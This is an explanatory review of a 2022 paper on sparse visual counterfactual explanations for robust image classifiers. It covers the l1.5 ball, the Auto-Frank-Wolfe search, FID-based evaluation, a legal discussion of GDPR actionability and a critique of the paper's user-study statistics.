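# Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space (Boreiko, Augustin, Croce, Berens and Hein, 2022)

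## What a visual counterfactual is and why the classifier must be robust

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the list has a thousand classes. The probabilities alone don't show what in the picture led to them. One way to find out is to alter the picture until a different class gets the highest probability, and then look at what had to change. The altered picture is called a visual counterfactual explanation (VCE), and the class it is altered towards is called the target class.

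*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) proposes a way to make visual counterfactuals with few changes to the image, guided only by the classifier. Valentyn Boreiko, Maximilian Augustin, Francesco Croce, Philipp Berens and Matthias Hein, who worked at the University of Tübingen, released the paper as a preprint in May 2022. It appeared that September at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition (GCPR) in Konstanz, and there is also a short workshop version.

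Boreiko and colleagues look for the smallest change to an image that leaves it realistic and makes the classifier choose another class with high confidence. Their opening example is a photograph of a cougar. In the workshop version, they report that the classifier's confidence is 0.42 for "cougar" on the original and 0.99 for "cheetah" on the altered picture. Most of the changes are to the animal, so a viewer can see which parts of its appearance count towards "cheetah" for this classifier.

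### From loan applications to pixels

The idea began with decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain an automated decision to the person on the receiving end without describing the inside of the model. Their example is a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they search for a new input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and gets the desired output $y'$:

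$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the model and $d$ is a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original. They raise $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. Boreiko and colleagues put $\lambda$ on the distance term instead, so a large $\lambda$ favours staying close to the original, but the trade-off is the same.

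The trouble with $\lambda$ is that it has no direct interpretation. Nobody can say what $\lambda = 0.3$ means for a photograph. So Boreiko and colleagues use a second formulation, which comes from Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*:

$$\arg\max_{x\,\in\,[0,1]^d\,\cap\,B(x_0,\epsilon)}\ \log \hat p(k\mid x)$$

The original image is $x_0$, the target class is $k$, and $\hat p(k\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $k$. The set $[0,1]^d$ keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The ball $B(x_0,\epsilon)$ contains all images whose distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$, the budget for how much the search may change the image. Distance is measured with the $l_p$ distance, $\|x-y\|_p = (\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^p)^{1/p}$, in which a larger $p$ makes big changes to single pixels count for more.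 Augustin and colleagues used $p = 2$, the ordinary Euclidean distance, while the 2022 paper uses $p = 1.5$ to get sparser changes.

The penalty version searches for the smallest change that reaches the target. The ball version limits the size of the change to $\epsilon$ and searches within that limit for the image with the highest target probability. It keeps changing the image after the decision has flipped, so the size of the change depends on the choice of $\epsilon$ and may not be the smallest that would flip the decision. The ball version also allows the target to be the image's current class. The result then shows what would make the classifier more confident in its current answer.

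Boreiko and colleagues want the changed image to have three properties. *Validity* means that the classifier assigns it to the target class. *Sparsity* means that it stays visually similar to the original, with changes confined to a few places so that a person can interpret them. *Realism* means that it looks like a real image, or technically, that it lies on the data manifold. The objective directly optimizes validity, and the ball keeps the changes sparse if the distance is well chosen. The formula has no term for realism, so realism has to come from the classifier, and most classifiers don't provide it.

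### Why an ordinary network gives noise

On a normally trained network, the search easily raises the probability of the target class to nearly 1, but a person looking at the picture still clearly sees the original class. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. When Augustin and colleagues ran the search on such a network, they got very high confidence straight away, with only high-frequency noise added to the picture.

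This is so easy because the search can change many numbers at once. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The paper's usual ImageNet budget, 50 in the l1.5 distance, is enough to shift every one of them by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is four or five brightness steps out of 255. Such a change is very hard to notice, but the network combines all 150,528 values, and the search can set the direction of each shift so that together they raise the target score.

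Wachter and colleagues had already called the adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" and warned that a search for a close possible world must also end in a *possible* one. Their data had three variables in one experiment and eight in the other, and even with three the search could fail. One version, used to find what would give a law student an average predicted grade, returned a prior grade-point average of −1.6. For natural images, they thought more research was needed on how to characterise a real image before anyone could rely on counterfactuals as explanations.

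One response is to use a generative model, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, and search only among its outputs. The results look right, but a viewer can't tell whether a feature came from the classifier or the generator, which is a problem when the goal is to explain the classifier. Both Tübingen papers avoid this approach for that reason and change the classifier instead.

The change is adversarial training, whose objective is

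$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in B(x,\epsilon)} L\big(y,\hat p_f(z)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximisation looks for the altered version $z$ on which the network does worst, within a small ball. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network so that it labels that version correctly too. The usual procedure for the inner step is projected gradient descent: move the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, pull it back into the ball, repeat. After enough of this, the network can no longer lean on patterns that a faint change would flip. What remains useful to it tends to be visible to people as well.

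This reasoning has a gap, because the counterfactuals lie far outside the region covered in training. The classifier that Boreiko and colleagues explain on ImageNet is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network. Its makers trained it against l2 changes of radius 3, then fine-tuned it (trained it briefly again) to make it robust to l1 changes and to l-infinity changes (which cap the shift of any single pixel value). This report calls it the multiple-norm robust model. The l1.5 counterfactuals made from it lie at an average l2 distance of 11.0 from their originals, nearly four times the training radius. Adversarial training aims to keep the label fixed within that radius, so only experiments can show what the network responds to that far outside it.

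Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, had supplied much of the evidence that changing an image to raise a robust classifier's score for a class gives sensible results. They drew a blurry random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the pictures of one class, then took gradient steps inside an l2 ball to raise the classifier's score for that class. This produced recognisable pictures for many ImageNet classes, even though the network had been trained only to classify. The same method filled in missing regions, turned horses into zebras and sharpened small images.

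Santurkar and colleagues' pictures beat those of BigGAN, then the leading purpose-built generator, by 259.0 to 233.1 on the Inception Score, which rewards pictures that a reference network labels with confidence. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. FID passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through a fixed network, fits a normal distribution to the features of each set, and measures how far apart the two distributions are. Santurkar and colleagues' explanation for the split is that their pictures are in essence adversarial examples, which tend to carry over from one network to another, so their Inception Score is higher than it should be.

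They also found that an l-infinity-robust classifier for horses and zebras gave poor translations, which they attributed to tasks so simple that a model can rely on backgrounds instead of animals. Such a translation fails as a picture of a zebra, but it is useful as an explanation because it can reveal that the classifier relies on the background.

### A test that a lazy method can pass

Boreiko and colleagues use FID as their main measure of realism, but they saw early that it doesn't measure whether an image shows the target class. FID compares a set of images with real images, so a method that returned real photographs unchanged would get an almost perfect score.

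So Boreiko and colleagues use two test sets. The first has 10,000 ordinary test images, each with its second most likely class as the target. A method that changes nothing scores well on these. The second has out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data. For ImageNet, they come from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two collections chosen to be hard for classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, they are the first 10,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The target is the class picked by an ensemble of the compared classifiers. A method that changes nothing scores badly on this second set, because the starting images are already far from the real images of the dataset. The researchers report both scores and their average, which in their experience agrees best with how the images look.

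### Which robustness, and at what price

The ImageNet comparison is fairly well controlled because it uses one architecture throughout. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the worst change an attacker can make within the stated radius. The FID scores are for l1.5 counterfactuals with a budget of 50.

| ResNet50, by training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 2 (%) | Robust accuracy, l1.5 radius 12.5 (%) | FID, ordinary images | FID, out-of-distribution |
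|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 50.3 |
| l2 | 57.9 | 45.7 | 37.4 | 8.4 | 24.3 |
| l2, then multiple-norm fine-tuning (the multiple-norm robust model) | 57.5 | 44.6 | 40.1 | 6.9 | 22.6 |
| l-infinity | 62.4 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 39.3 |
| l-infinity, then multiple-norm fine-tuning | 57.6 | 44.5 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 23.3 |

On ordinary images, the plain network scores 9.4, fairly close to the robust network's 6.9 (lower is better). On out-of-distribution images, the gap is much wider, at 50.3 for the plain network and 22.6 for the robust one. This is an example of the lazy-method problem. Without the out-of-distribution test set, the argument for using a robust classifier would depend mostly on visual inspection.

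The l-infinity model is more accurate than the other robust models, but its out-of-distribution score of 39.3 is closer to the plain network's than to theirs. It was trained against tiny changes to every pixel, at most 4/255 each. An l1.5 ball also allows larger changes to fewer pixels, and the model's robust accuracy there is only 2.8%. The search presumably exploits this weakness. A single epoch of multiple-norm fine-tuning (one pass through the training images) removes most of it, lowering the score to 23.3 but also lowering the accuracy to 57.6%. The classifier therefore has to be robust to the particular kind of change that the search may make.

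Using a robust classifier lowers accuracy by 18.5 points, from 76.0% to 57.5%. This is a serious problem for an explanation method, because someone who wants to know why the 76% network called a cougar a cougar gets an explanation of a different network, which makes far more mistakes. Later in 2022, four of the five authors tried to remove the need for a robust classifier by using a diffusion model, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues).

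On CIFAR-10 the comparison is wider and messier, because the classifiers differ in architecture, size and training data. One of them comes from the 2020 paper. Augustin and colleagues called their training procedure RATIO, and it adds a second term to adversarial training:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} L\big(y,\hat p_f(z)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_o} L\big(\mathbf{1}/K,\hat p_f(z)\big)\Big]$$

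The first expectation averages over the ordinary training images. The second averages over unrelated images, for which the correct output is $\mathbf{1}/K$, an equal probability for each of the $K$ classes, even after the worst small change. The network learns to give low confidence until features of a class appear. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this made little difference to the counterfactuals, since plain adversarial training produced pointed ears for cats and antlers for deer about as well. For unrelated images, networks with plain adversarial training gave high confidence before any strong class features were visible, while networks trained with RATIO mostly did not.

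The table gives the results for l1.5 counterfactuals with a budget of 6, and l2 robust accuracy at radius 0.5.

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy (%) | l2 robust accuracy (%) | FID, ordinary images | FID, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | Ordinary | 97.4 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 62.7 |
| RST-s | Random noise only | 87.9 | 71.4 | 8.5 | 51.6 |
| RATIO | l2, on ordinary and unrelated images | 94.0 | 79.9 | 11.7 | 30.4 |
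| GU | l2, with extra data | 94.7 | 81.7 | 12.3 | 52.5 |
| GU+FT | GU, fine-tuned for multiple norms | 90.8 | 79.2 | 9.2 | 43.4 |

GU has the highest l2 robust accuracy but doesn't produce the best images. Fine-tuning it for multiple norms improves both FID scores, though it lowers accuracy by 3.9 points and slightly reduces l2 robustness. RATIO does far better than the others on out-of-distribution images, but that result is weaker evidence because its training took unrelated pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same collection used for the out-of-distribution test.

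The scores also disagree with the authors' eyes. Looking at l2 counterfactuals, Boreiko and colleagues put GU among the three best classifiers and found that RST-s changed the images very little and added few features of the target class. Yet RST-s has the better FID on both test sets, in this table and for the l2 counterfactuals as well. The out-of-distribution set was supposed to catch that kind of laziness, and in this case it didn't. BiT-M's ordinary-image score of 12.2, level with GU's, has a similar cause. The search reaches maximum confidence well inside the ball and stops there, so the picture hardly changes. The workshop version carries a warning that FID needs great care here, and the numbers bear it out. (The paper's printed averages need care too. BiT-M's is 42.5, though its two parts average 37.5, and RATIO's is 19.5 where the parts give about 21.)

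A smaller experiment in the appendix holds the architecture fixed and varies only the l2 training radius, from 0.1 to 1. Boreiko and colleagues judged 0.1 too small, saw little difference between 0.25 and 0.75, and noticed more artefacts again at 1. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 80.6% as the radius grew, so raising it past 0.25 reduced accuracy with little visible benefit.

The evidence that this kind of search needs a classifier with at least some robustness is strong, since neither the plain ImageNet network nor BiT-M gave meaningful images. There is much weaker evidence for how to rank robust classifiers against one another, because the ranking relies on a score that can be good even when the images are left unchanged.

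### Can anyone act on a changed picture?

Boreiko and colleagues also claim that counterfactuals are "actionable" and "thus are close to what the GDPR requires" (the GDPR is the European Union's data protection regulation). The paper uses "actionable" in two senses. In a list of criteria taken from a survey of the field, a change is actionable if a human can carry it out. Later, it is actionable if the user understands how to influence the decision. Actionability is not among the three properties they set out to achieve.

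The claim fails for images in the first sense. The loan applicant can look for a better-paid job, but someone a classifier rejected based on a photograph can't edit the pixels of their face, and a patient can't rearrange an X-ray. The second sense is weaker and more plausible, but it also applies to many explanations that nobody would call actionable.

The source that the paper cites doesn't support its link between "actionable" explanations and the GDPR either. Wachter and colleagues separated three uses of an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better result next time. They wrote that the third use, the actionable one, "is not directly addressed in the GDPR", and they offered counterfactuals as something that would go beyond the regulation.

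The law has since moved toward the paper's position. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court found that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision was made (full judgment on BAILII). Handing over an algorithm does not satisfy that right. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is very nearly the loan counterfactual. This supports the paper's claim for data such as incomes and addresses. Images pose a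 problem, because the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a counterfactual computed on a robust substitute classifier would describe a different procedure. Article 86 of the AI Act, which was still a draft when the paper came out, adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

A developer is much better placed to act on a counterfactual than the person in the photograph. If the counterfactuals for a class repeatedly add things unrelated to that class, the developer can trace the association to its source in the training images, then fix the data or retrain. Boreiko and colleagues describe their method as a "debugging tool" and demonstrate this use.

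## How the method keeps changes sparse: the l1.5 ball and its search algorithm

A developer can learn from a counterfactual only if its changes are few enough to make out. The search can use any change within the ball to raise the target probability, so the ball's shape determines whether the changes are concentrated in one place or spread over the whole image.

### What each ball has room for

An $l_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ limits the sum of $|\delta_i|^p$ to $\epsilon^p$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value of the image. With $p = 2$, a hundred changes of 0.1 add as much to this sum as a single change of 1, although their total change is ten times as large. With $p = 1$, only ten changes of 0.1 match a single change of 1, so spreading the change over many values gains nothing. With $p = 1.5$ the number is about 32, which leaves some advantage to small changes but much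 less than under $l_2$.

On ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues use budgets of 400 for l1, 50 for l1.5 and 12 for l2. The table shows how many values the search can change by a given amount under each budget, again assuming a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The last row gives the largest possible change if every value changes by the same amount.

| Size of each shift | l1, budget 400 | l1.5, budget 50 | l2, budget 12 |
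|---|---|---|---|
| Full range (255 levels) | 400 values | 354 values | 144 values |
| Half the range | 800 values | 1,000 values | 576 values |
| A tenth of the range | 4,000 values | 11,180 values | 14,400 values |
| All 150,528 values at once | 0.7 levels | 4.5 levels | 7.9 levels |

Of the three balls, l2 has the most room for faint changes, l1 for extreme ones, and l1.5 for shifts between roughly 42 and 199 levels. Shifts in that range are plainly visible but don't have to turn a pixel pure red or pure green.

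In one example, the multiple-norm robust model misclassifies a photograph of a dung beetle as a tiger beetle, and the target is the correct class. In the l1 ball, the search turns single pixels to extreme, unnatural colours. In the l2 ball, it alters the background as well as the beetle, while in the l1.5 ball the changes stay mostly on the insect. In the workshop version, Boreiko and colleagues report a probability for "dung beetle" of 0.88 with l1, 0.99 with l1.5 and 1.00 with l2. The probabilities are nearly the same (0.90, 0.99 and 1.00) for a CIFAR-10 image of a cat misclassified as a truck, with budgets of 20, 6 and 2.5 respectively.

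This comparison depends on the radii, since a larger ball of any shape allows a bigger change. Boreiko and colleagues chose radii at which the classifier is confident on average and meaningful changes are visible. They also measured the l1.5 counterfactuals in the l2 norm and found an average size of 11.0, close to the l2 radius of 12. The size of the change alone therefore doesn't explain why the l2 images look worse.

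The same figure roughly indicates how sparse the changes are. If the search uses its whole l1.5 budget, an l2 size of 11.0 corresponds to changing about 8,800 values, or 6% of the image, by 30 levels each. The changes are concentrated, but not limited to a few pixels.

A counterfactual with an l2 size of 11.0 lies inside the l2 ball, so the l2 search could have returned it. The search returned a different picture, presumably because spreading the change into the background raises the target probability a little further. The sparsity therefore comes from the l1.5 ball and is little evidence of whether the classifier itself relies on a few places. If the classifier does add up faint evidence from the background, an l2 counterfactual can show this, but an l1.5 counterfactual will mostly leave it out. That may be a good tradeoff for a human reader.

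No single radius suits every picture. For a misclassified photograph of a coral reef, the probability of "valley" is 0.79 at a radius of 50, 0.94 at 75 and 0.98 at 100, while "volcano" reaches 0.91 at 50. Turning a soccer ball into a tennis ball fails even at 100. The soccer ball is mostly black and white, and making a white pixel pure yellow means changing one of its three color values by the full range (two for a black pixel). A radius of 100 allows 1,000 such changes, enough for a white patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. The confidence stays below 80%, whereas valid counterfactuals typically reach 97% or more, so in this case the user at least gets a warning. Boreiko and colleagues think the best option is to let users vary the radius and watch the picture change.

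### Searching without a projection

Such searches usually use the projected gradient method from adversarial training, which moves the image back to the nearest point in the ball after each step. For l2, this projection shrinks the whole change by one factor, and for l-infinity it cuts off each value at the limit. The projection onto the l1 ball is also fast to compute. Boreiko and colleagues write that no efficient projection is available for $p = 1.5$.

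This is a little too strong, because the nearest point in an l1.5 ball can be computed numerically. Each of its values comes from a quadratic equation that depends on a single shared Lagrange multiplier, which a numerical search can find. But there is no ready formula, and the paper's alternative works for every $p$ above 1. Projections can be inconvenient even where good procedures exist. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) gives the computation required for the l1 projection as a reason to avoid projecting at all.

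The alternative is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s. At iteration $t$ it computes the gradient of the log-probability of the target class $k$ at the current image $x^t$. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to each value. The algorithm then pretends that these effects stay constant over the whole ball and finds the allowed image that would be best if they did:

$$s^t = \arg\max_{s\,\in\,B_p(x_0,\epsilon)\,\cap\,[0,1]^d}\ \langle s,\ \nabla \log \hat p(k\mid x^t)\rangle$$

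This is the linear subproblem. Its solution $s^t$ lies at the edge of the allowed region, usually far from the current image, where the gradient is no longer a good guide. So the algorithm goes only part of the way there:

$$x^{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t)\,x^t + \gamma_t\,s^t,\qquad 0<\gamma_t<1$$

The new image is a weighted average of two allowed images. The ball and the set of valid pixel values are both convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points. The average is therefore also allowed, so the algorithm doesn't need to project it back into the allowed set.

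The search also needs a step size $\gamma_t$, and the practical performance of Frank-Wolfe methods "often depends critically" on this choice (Giang-Tran, Shafiee and Ho-Nguyen, 2026, *Auto-Conditioned Frank-Wolfe Algorithms*). Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks on classifiers used either a constant $\gamma_0$ or the decaying schedule $\gamma_0/(\gamma_0+t)$. Both require tuning $\gamma_0$, and the decaying schedule does not depend on the total number of iterations.

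Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW) borrows a rule that two of the five authors had designed for projected gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It reviews progress at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 75 iterations fall at iterations 17, 31, 43, 53, 60, 66 and 70. The step size halves at a checkpoint under either of two conditions:

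- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the objective.
- The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the best value found has not improved since then.

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best image so far, so it ranges widely over the ball at first and later refines a good candidate. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of the ordinary method, each with a step size set by hand, on 43 l-infinity-robust models. With the cross-entropy loss, which uses the same log-probability as the counterfactual objective, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

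In the first version of the 2022 paper, AFW keeps this scheme but replaces APGD's gradient step, projection and momentum term with the weighted average above. The step size is a fraction of the distance to $s^t$, so it starts at 0.75 whatever the shape of the ball. Boreiko and colleagues run the search with five random restarts of 75 iterations each, or 375 steps per counterfactual, and keep the image with the highest target probability.

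The revised version gives different formulas for the step size in its main text and appendix. The appendix formula exceeds 1 in the first steps, which can't be right as printed. Starting from the original image, a step size of 1.5 would produce a change 1.5 times as large as the budget, and the method would lose the guarantee that makes projection unnecessary. Either the formula has a misprint or the program caps it. For reproducing the results, the released code, SVCEs_code, is a better source for the rule than the paper.

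### Solving the linear subproblem exactly

Each iteration requires computing $s^t$, which the limits on pixel values make harder. Without those limits, the best point in an $l_p$ ball has a simple formula. Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks used that formula and then clipped values outside the range from 0 to 1, which wastes part of the budget. Boreiko and colleagues prove a proposition that gives the best point within both the ball and the pixel limits.

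Write $w$ for the gradient and $\delta = s - x_0$ for the change from the original image. The problem is to maximise $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ subject to $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$ and $x_0+\delta\in[0,1]^d$. For $p>1$ the solution is

$$\delta_i^* = \min\Big\{r_i,\ \Big(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu^*}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}\Big\}\,\operatorname{sign} w_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the room that the value has in the direction of its gradient: $1-x_{0,i}$ if it should rise and $x_{0,i}$ if it should fall. The number $\mu^*$ is the same for all values and sets the overall size of the change so that it exactly uses up the budget. (If the budget is so large that every value can go to its limit, every value simply does.)

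Before any value reaches its limit, each change is proportional to the gradient raised to the power $1/(p-1)$, so $p$ controls how strongly the changes concentrate on values with large gradients. For $p=2$ the power is 1, and a value with twice the gradient gets twice the change. For $p=1.5$ the power is 2, and it gets four times the change. At $p=1.1$ it would get 1,024 times the change, and as $p$ approaches 1 the whole budget goes to the values with the largest gradient until they reach their limits. The l1.5 ball therefore favours the values that most affect the classifier's output but still changes others. A finished counterfactual combines the solutions from many iterations, so its changes are only loosely proportional to the squared gradient.

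An example with three grey pixels shows how much clipping reduces the gain, the rise in log-probability that the linear approximation predicts. The gain is each pixel's gradient times its change, summed over the three pixels. Each pixel has the value 0.5, so it can change by at most 0.5. The l1.5 distance from the original image can be at most 0.8.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
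| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Best change without pixel limits | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.05 | not allowed |
| The same change, clipped | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.41 |
| Change from the proposition | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 3.06 |

The unrestricted changes are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, the squares of the gradients. Pixel 1 would have to change by 0.73, but it can change by at most 0.5. Clipping reduces its change to 0.5 and doesn't alter the other two, so the l1.5 size of the whole change is only 0.58 out of the permitted 0.8. The proposition's solution uses the rest to change pixels 2 and 3 further, still in the ratio 4 to 1, which raises the gain by 27% over clipping.

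The proof uses Lagrange multipliers. Signs don't matter, so let $v_i=|w_i|$ and let $\eta_i$ be the size of each change, between 0 and $r_i$. At the optimum, each change with a nonzero gradient and $r_i>0$ either reaches its limit, $\eta_i=r_i$, or satisfies $v_i = p\mu\,\eta_i^{p-1}$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier. Solving this equation for $\eta_i$ gives the power rule. Increasing $\mu$ makes the changes smaller, so the sum $\sum_i\eta_i^p$ falls, and one value of $\mu$ makes it equal to $\epsilon^p$.

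To find $\mu^*$, the algorithm computes the threshold $v_i/(p\,r_i^{p-1})$ for each $i$. When $\mu$ is below this threshold, the change to value $i$ is at its limit. In the three-pixel case the thresholds are 3.77, 1.89 and 0.94. The total change is inside the ball at $\mu=3.77$ and outside it at 1.89, so $\mu^*$ lies between them, with pixel 1 at its limit and the other two not. A closed formula then gives $\mu^*=1.95$. For a whole image, the slowest part is sorting the thresholds, which takes on the order of $d\log d$ operations for $d$ values. This takes little time compared with running a 50-layer network and computing its gradient.

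### How well the search does

Boreiko and colleagues compared AFW with 15 versions of Frank-Wolfe that used hand-set step sizes, nine constant and six decaying. They ran the comparison on the multiple-norm robust model with an l2 ball of radius 12, 75 iterations and 1,000 ImageNet images, using the second most likely class as the target. AFW reached a higher average log-probability than all 15. APGD did slightly better than AFW, but it could be included only because projecting onto the l2 ball is easy.

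AFW doesn't always beat tuned schedules. In a comparison of Frank-Wolfe variants at different run lengths, AFW came first with 75 iterations, the setting used for the counterfactuals, and second with 25 and with 125. On CIFAR-10, in an l2 ball of radius 2.5, two of the hand-set versions beat it, and a decaying schedule got the best result of all, ahead of APGD too. Boreiko and colleagues reply that users would have to retune $\gamma_0$ for each classifier and each ball. This is a fair reason to use AFW as a convenient default, but it doesn't show that AFW is the strongest optimiser available.

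They also compared AFW with APGD in the l2 ball, generating 10,000 counterfactuals per dataset with each. APGD reached slightly higher final target probabilities, so they used it for the l1 and l2 counterfactuals and kept AFW for l1.5. The difference in target probability is small, and it puts their own l1.5 method at a disadvantage.

Using the proposition instead of clipping gave a small but consistent improvement in the paper's CIFAR-10 test. However, that test used the l2 ball, where changes are spread thinly and fewer values should reach their limits. The benefit should be larger at $p=1.5$, because the squared rule prescribes much larger moves for the values with the steepest gradients.

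## How sparse and realistic the images are, and how diffusion methods compare

A better search raises the target probability, but a high target probability doesn't show that an image is realistic, because adversarial examples have one too. Boreiko and colleagues tested whether the l1.5 ball gives more realistic images and more concentrated changes than the l1 and l2 balls by comparing FID scores, measuring where the changes fall, and asking people to rate the images.

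### An advantage that depends on the classifier

On the multiple-norm robust model, the l1 ball has clearly the worst average of the two FID scores (lower is better), at 22.6, compared with 14.8 for l1.5 and 15.5 for l2. The gap between l1.5 and l2 is much smaller, and l2 scores better on some other versions of the same ResNet50.

| ResNet50, by training | Average FID, l1.5 (budget 50) | Average FID, l2 (budget 12) |
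|---|---|---|
| l2 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| l-infinity | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| l2, then multiple-norm fine-tuning (the multiple-norm robust model) | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| l-infinity, then multiple-norm fine-tuning | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| l2, then l1 fine-tuning | 16.3 | 19.0 |

Both robust models without fine-tuning score better with the l2 ball, while all three whose fine-tuning included l1 changes score better with l1.5. Among robust models, the advantage of l1.5 therefore seems to come from training against concentrated changes. The ordinary ResNet50 also scores better with l1.5 (29.8 versus 40.1), but its counterfactuals aren't meaningful.

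The result is even less certain on CIFAR-10. For GU+FT, the large network fine-tuned for multiple norms, l1.5 averages 26.3 in one of the paper's tables and 28.8 in another, while l2 averages 26.7 in both. Which norm does better depends on which table is right. A different choice of target classes is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the l2 scores are identical in the two tables.

Boreiko and colleagues also write that the FID scores indicate greater sparsity. FID doesn't measure how many pixels changed, so that claim needs other evidence.

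### Do the changes land on the object?

Some of that evidence comes from ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks which pixels of an ImageNet picture belong to the object. Boreiko and colleagues took 2,048 pictures with one connected object each. For every counterfactual, they computed how much each pixel changed, as a share of the total change, and used this to calculate three measures. The first is the average distance from the changed pixels to the nearest pixel of the object, weighted by the size of the change. The second is the share of the total change that lies inside the object. The third is the overlap between the object and the most-changed pixels, taking just enough of these pixels to account for 95% of the total change. It equals the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

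The overlap is 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The l1 changes are well placed but too few to cover the object. For l2, the average distance is 14.38 pixels, and 57% of the change lies inside the object.

The example shown with these numbers, a Samoyed turned into a Pomeranian, has a much larger gap between the norms. Its average distance is 0.04 pixels for l1, 2.85 for l1.5 and 77.82 for l2, with target probabilities of 0.33, 0.94 and 0.99 respectively. This l2 distance is more than five times the l2 average, so the example is an unusually bad case for l2.

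The overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are. If an object fills 35% of the picture, a change spread evenly over the whole image would score about 0.34, which is roughly the l2 score. An l1.5 counterfactual could reach 0.38 by covering part of the object and little else. The other two measures distinguish these cases better.

A high score also isn't always good. If a classifier recognises Samoyeds partly by the snow around them, a faithful explanation should change the snow, which would lower its score.

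### Eighteen researchers and 94 images

Eighteen machine-learning researchers volunteered to judge the images in the user study. None worked on visual counterfactuals or had seen the images before. For each of 94 target images, they marked which of the l1, l1.5 and l2 versions were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle yet understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none.

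| Marked as | l1 (%) | l1.5 (%) | l2 (%) | p-value, l1.5 against l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 0.02 |
| Meaningful | 37.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 0.6 |
| Subtle | 34.7 | 49.1 | 41.5 | 0.000053 |

The p-values come from a two-sample binomial test, which treats every rating as an independent observation. Given the percentages, the p-values correspond to roughly 1,400 independent ratings per method, but the ratings came from only 18 people and 94 images. If one hummingbird image happens to turn out well in the l1.5 ball, a dozen people may all mark it, and their marks provide less evidence than a dozen independent ratings would.

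The test also does not account for the same person judging the three versions together. This could make the evidence look weaker than it is, because differences between easy and hard pictures cancel out in a paired comparison. A logistic regression with random effects for person and image would fix both problems.

The subtlety result would probably remain significant under a better test, because its p-value would rise above 0.05 only if the variance of the difference were about four times what the test assumes. The realism result would lose significance at 1.4 times the assumed variance, and its p-value of 0.02 is already above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. So the study gives good evidence that people find l1.5 counterfactuals subtler than l2 ones, weak evidence that they find them more realistic, and no evidence that they find them more meaningful.

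A bigger limitation is that participants rated the images as pictures, not as explanations, and never had to predict what the classifier would do with a new image. They also judged "meaningful" by their own idea of the target class, so a counterfactual that correctly showed a classifier relying on something irrelevant would be rated lower.

### Failures, and whose fault they are

The best-rated pictures showed a hummingbird changed into a brambling and a promontory changed into a volcano. One of the worst-rated showed a paddle that was supposed to become a bearskin, the tall fur hat that some guards wear. This change failed with all three balls, and Boreiko and colleagues say that the budget was too small for it.

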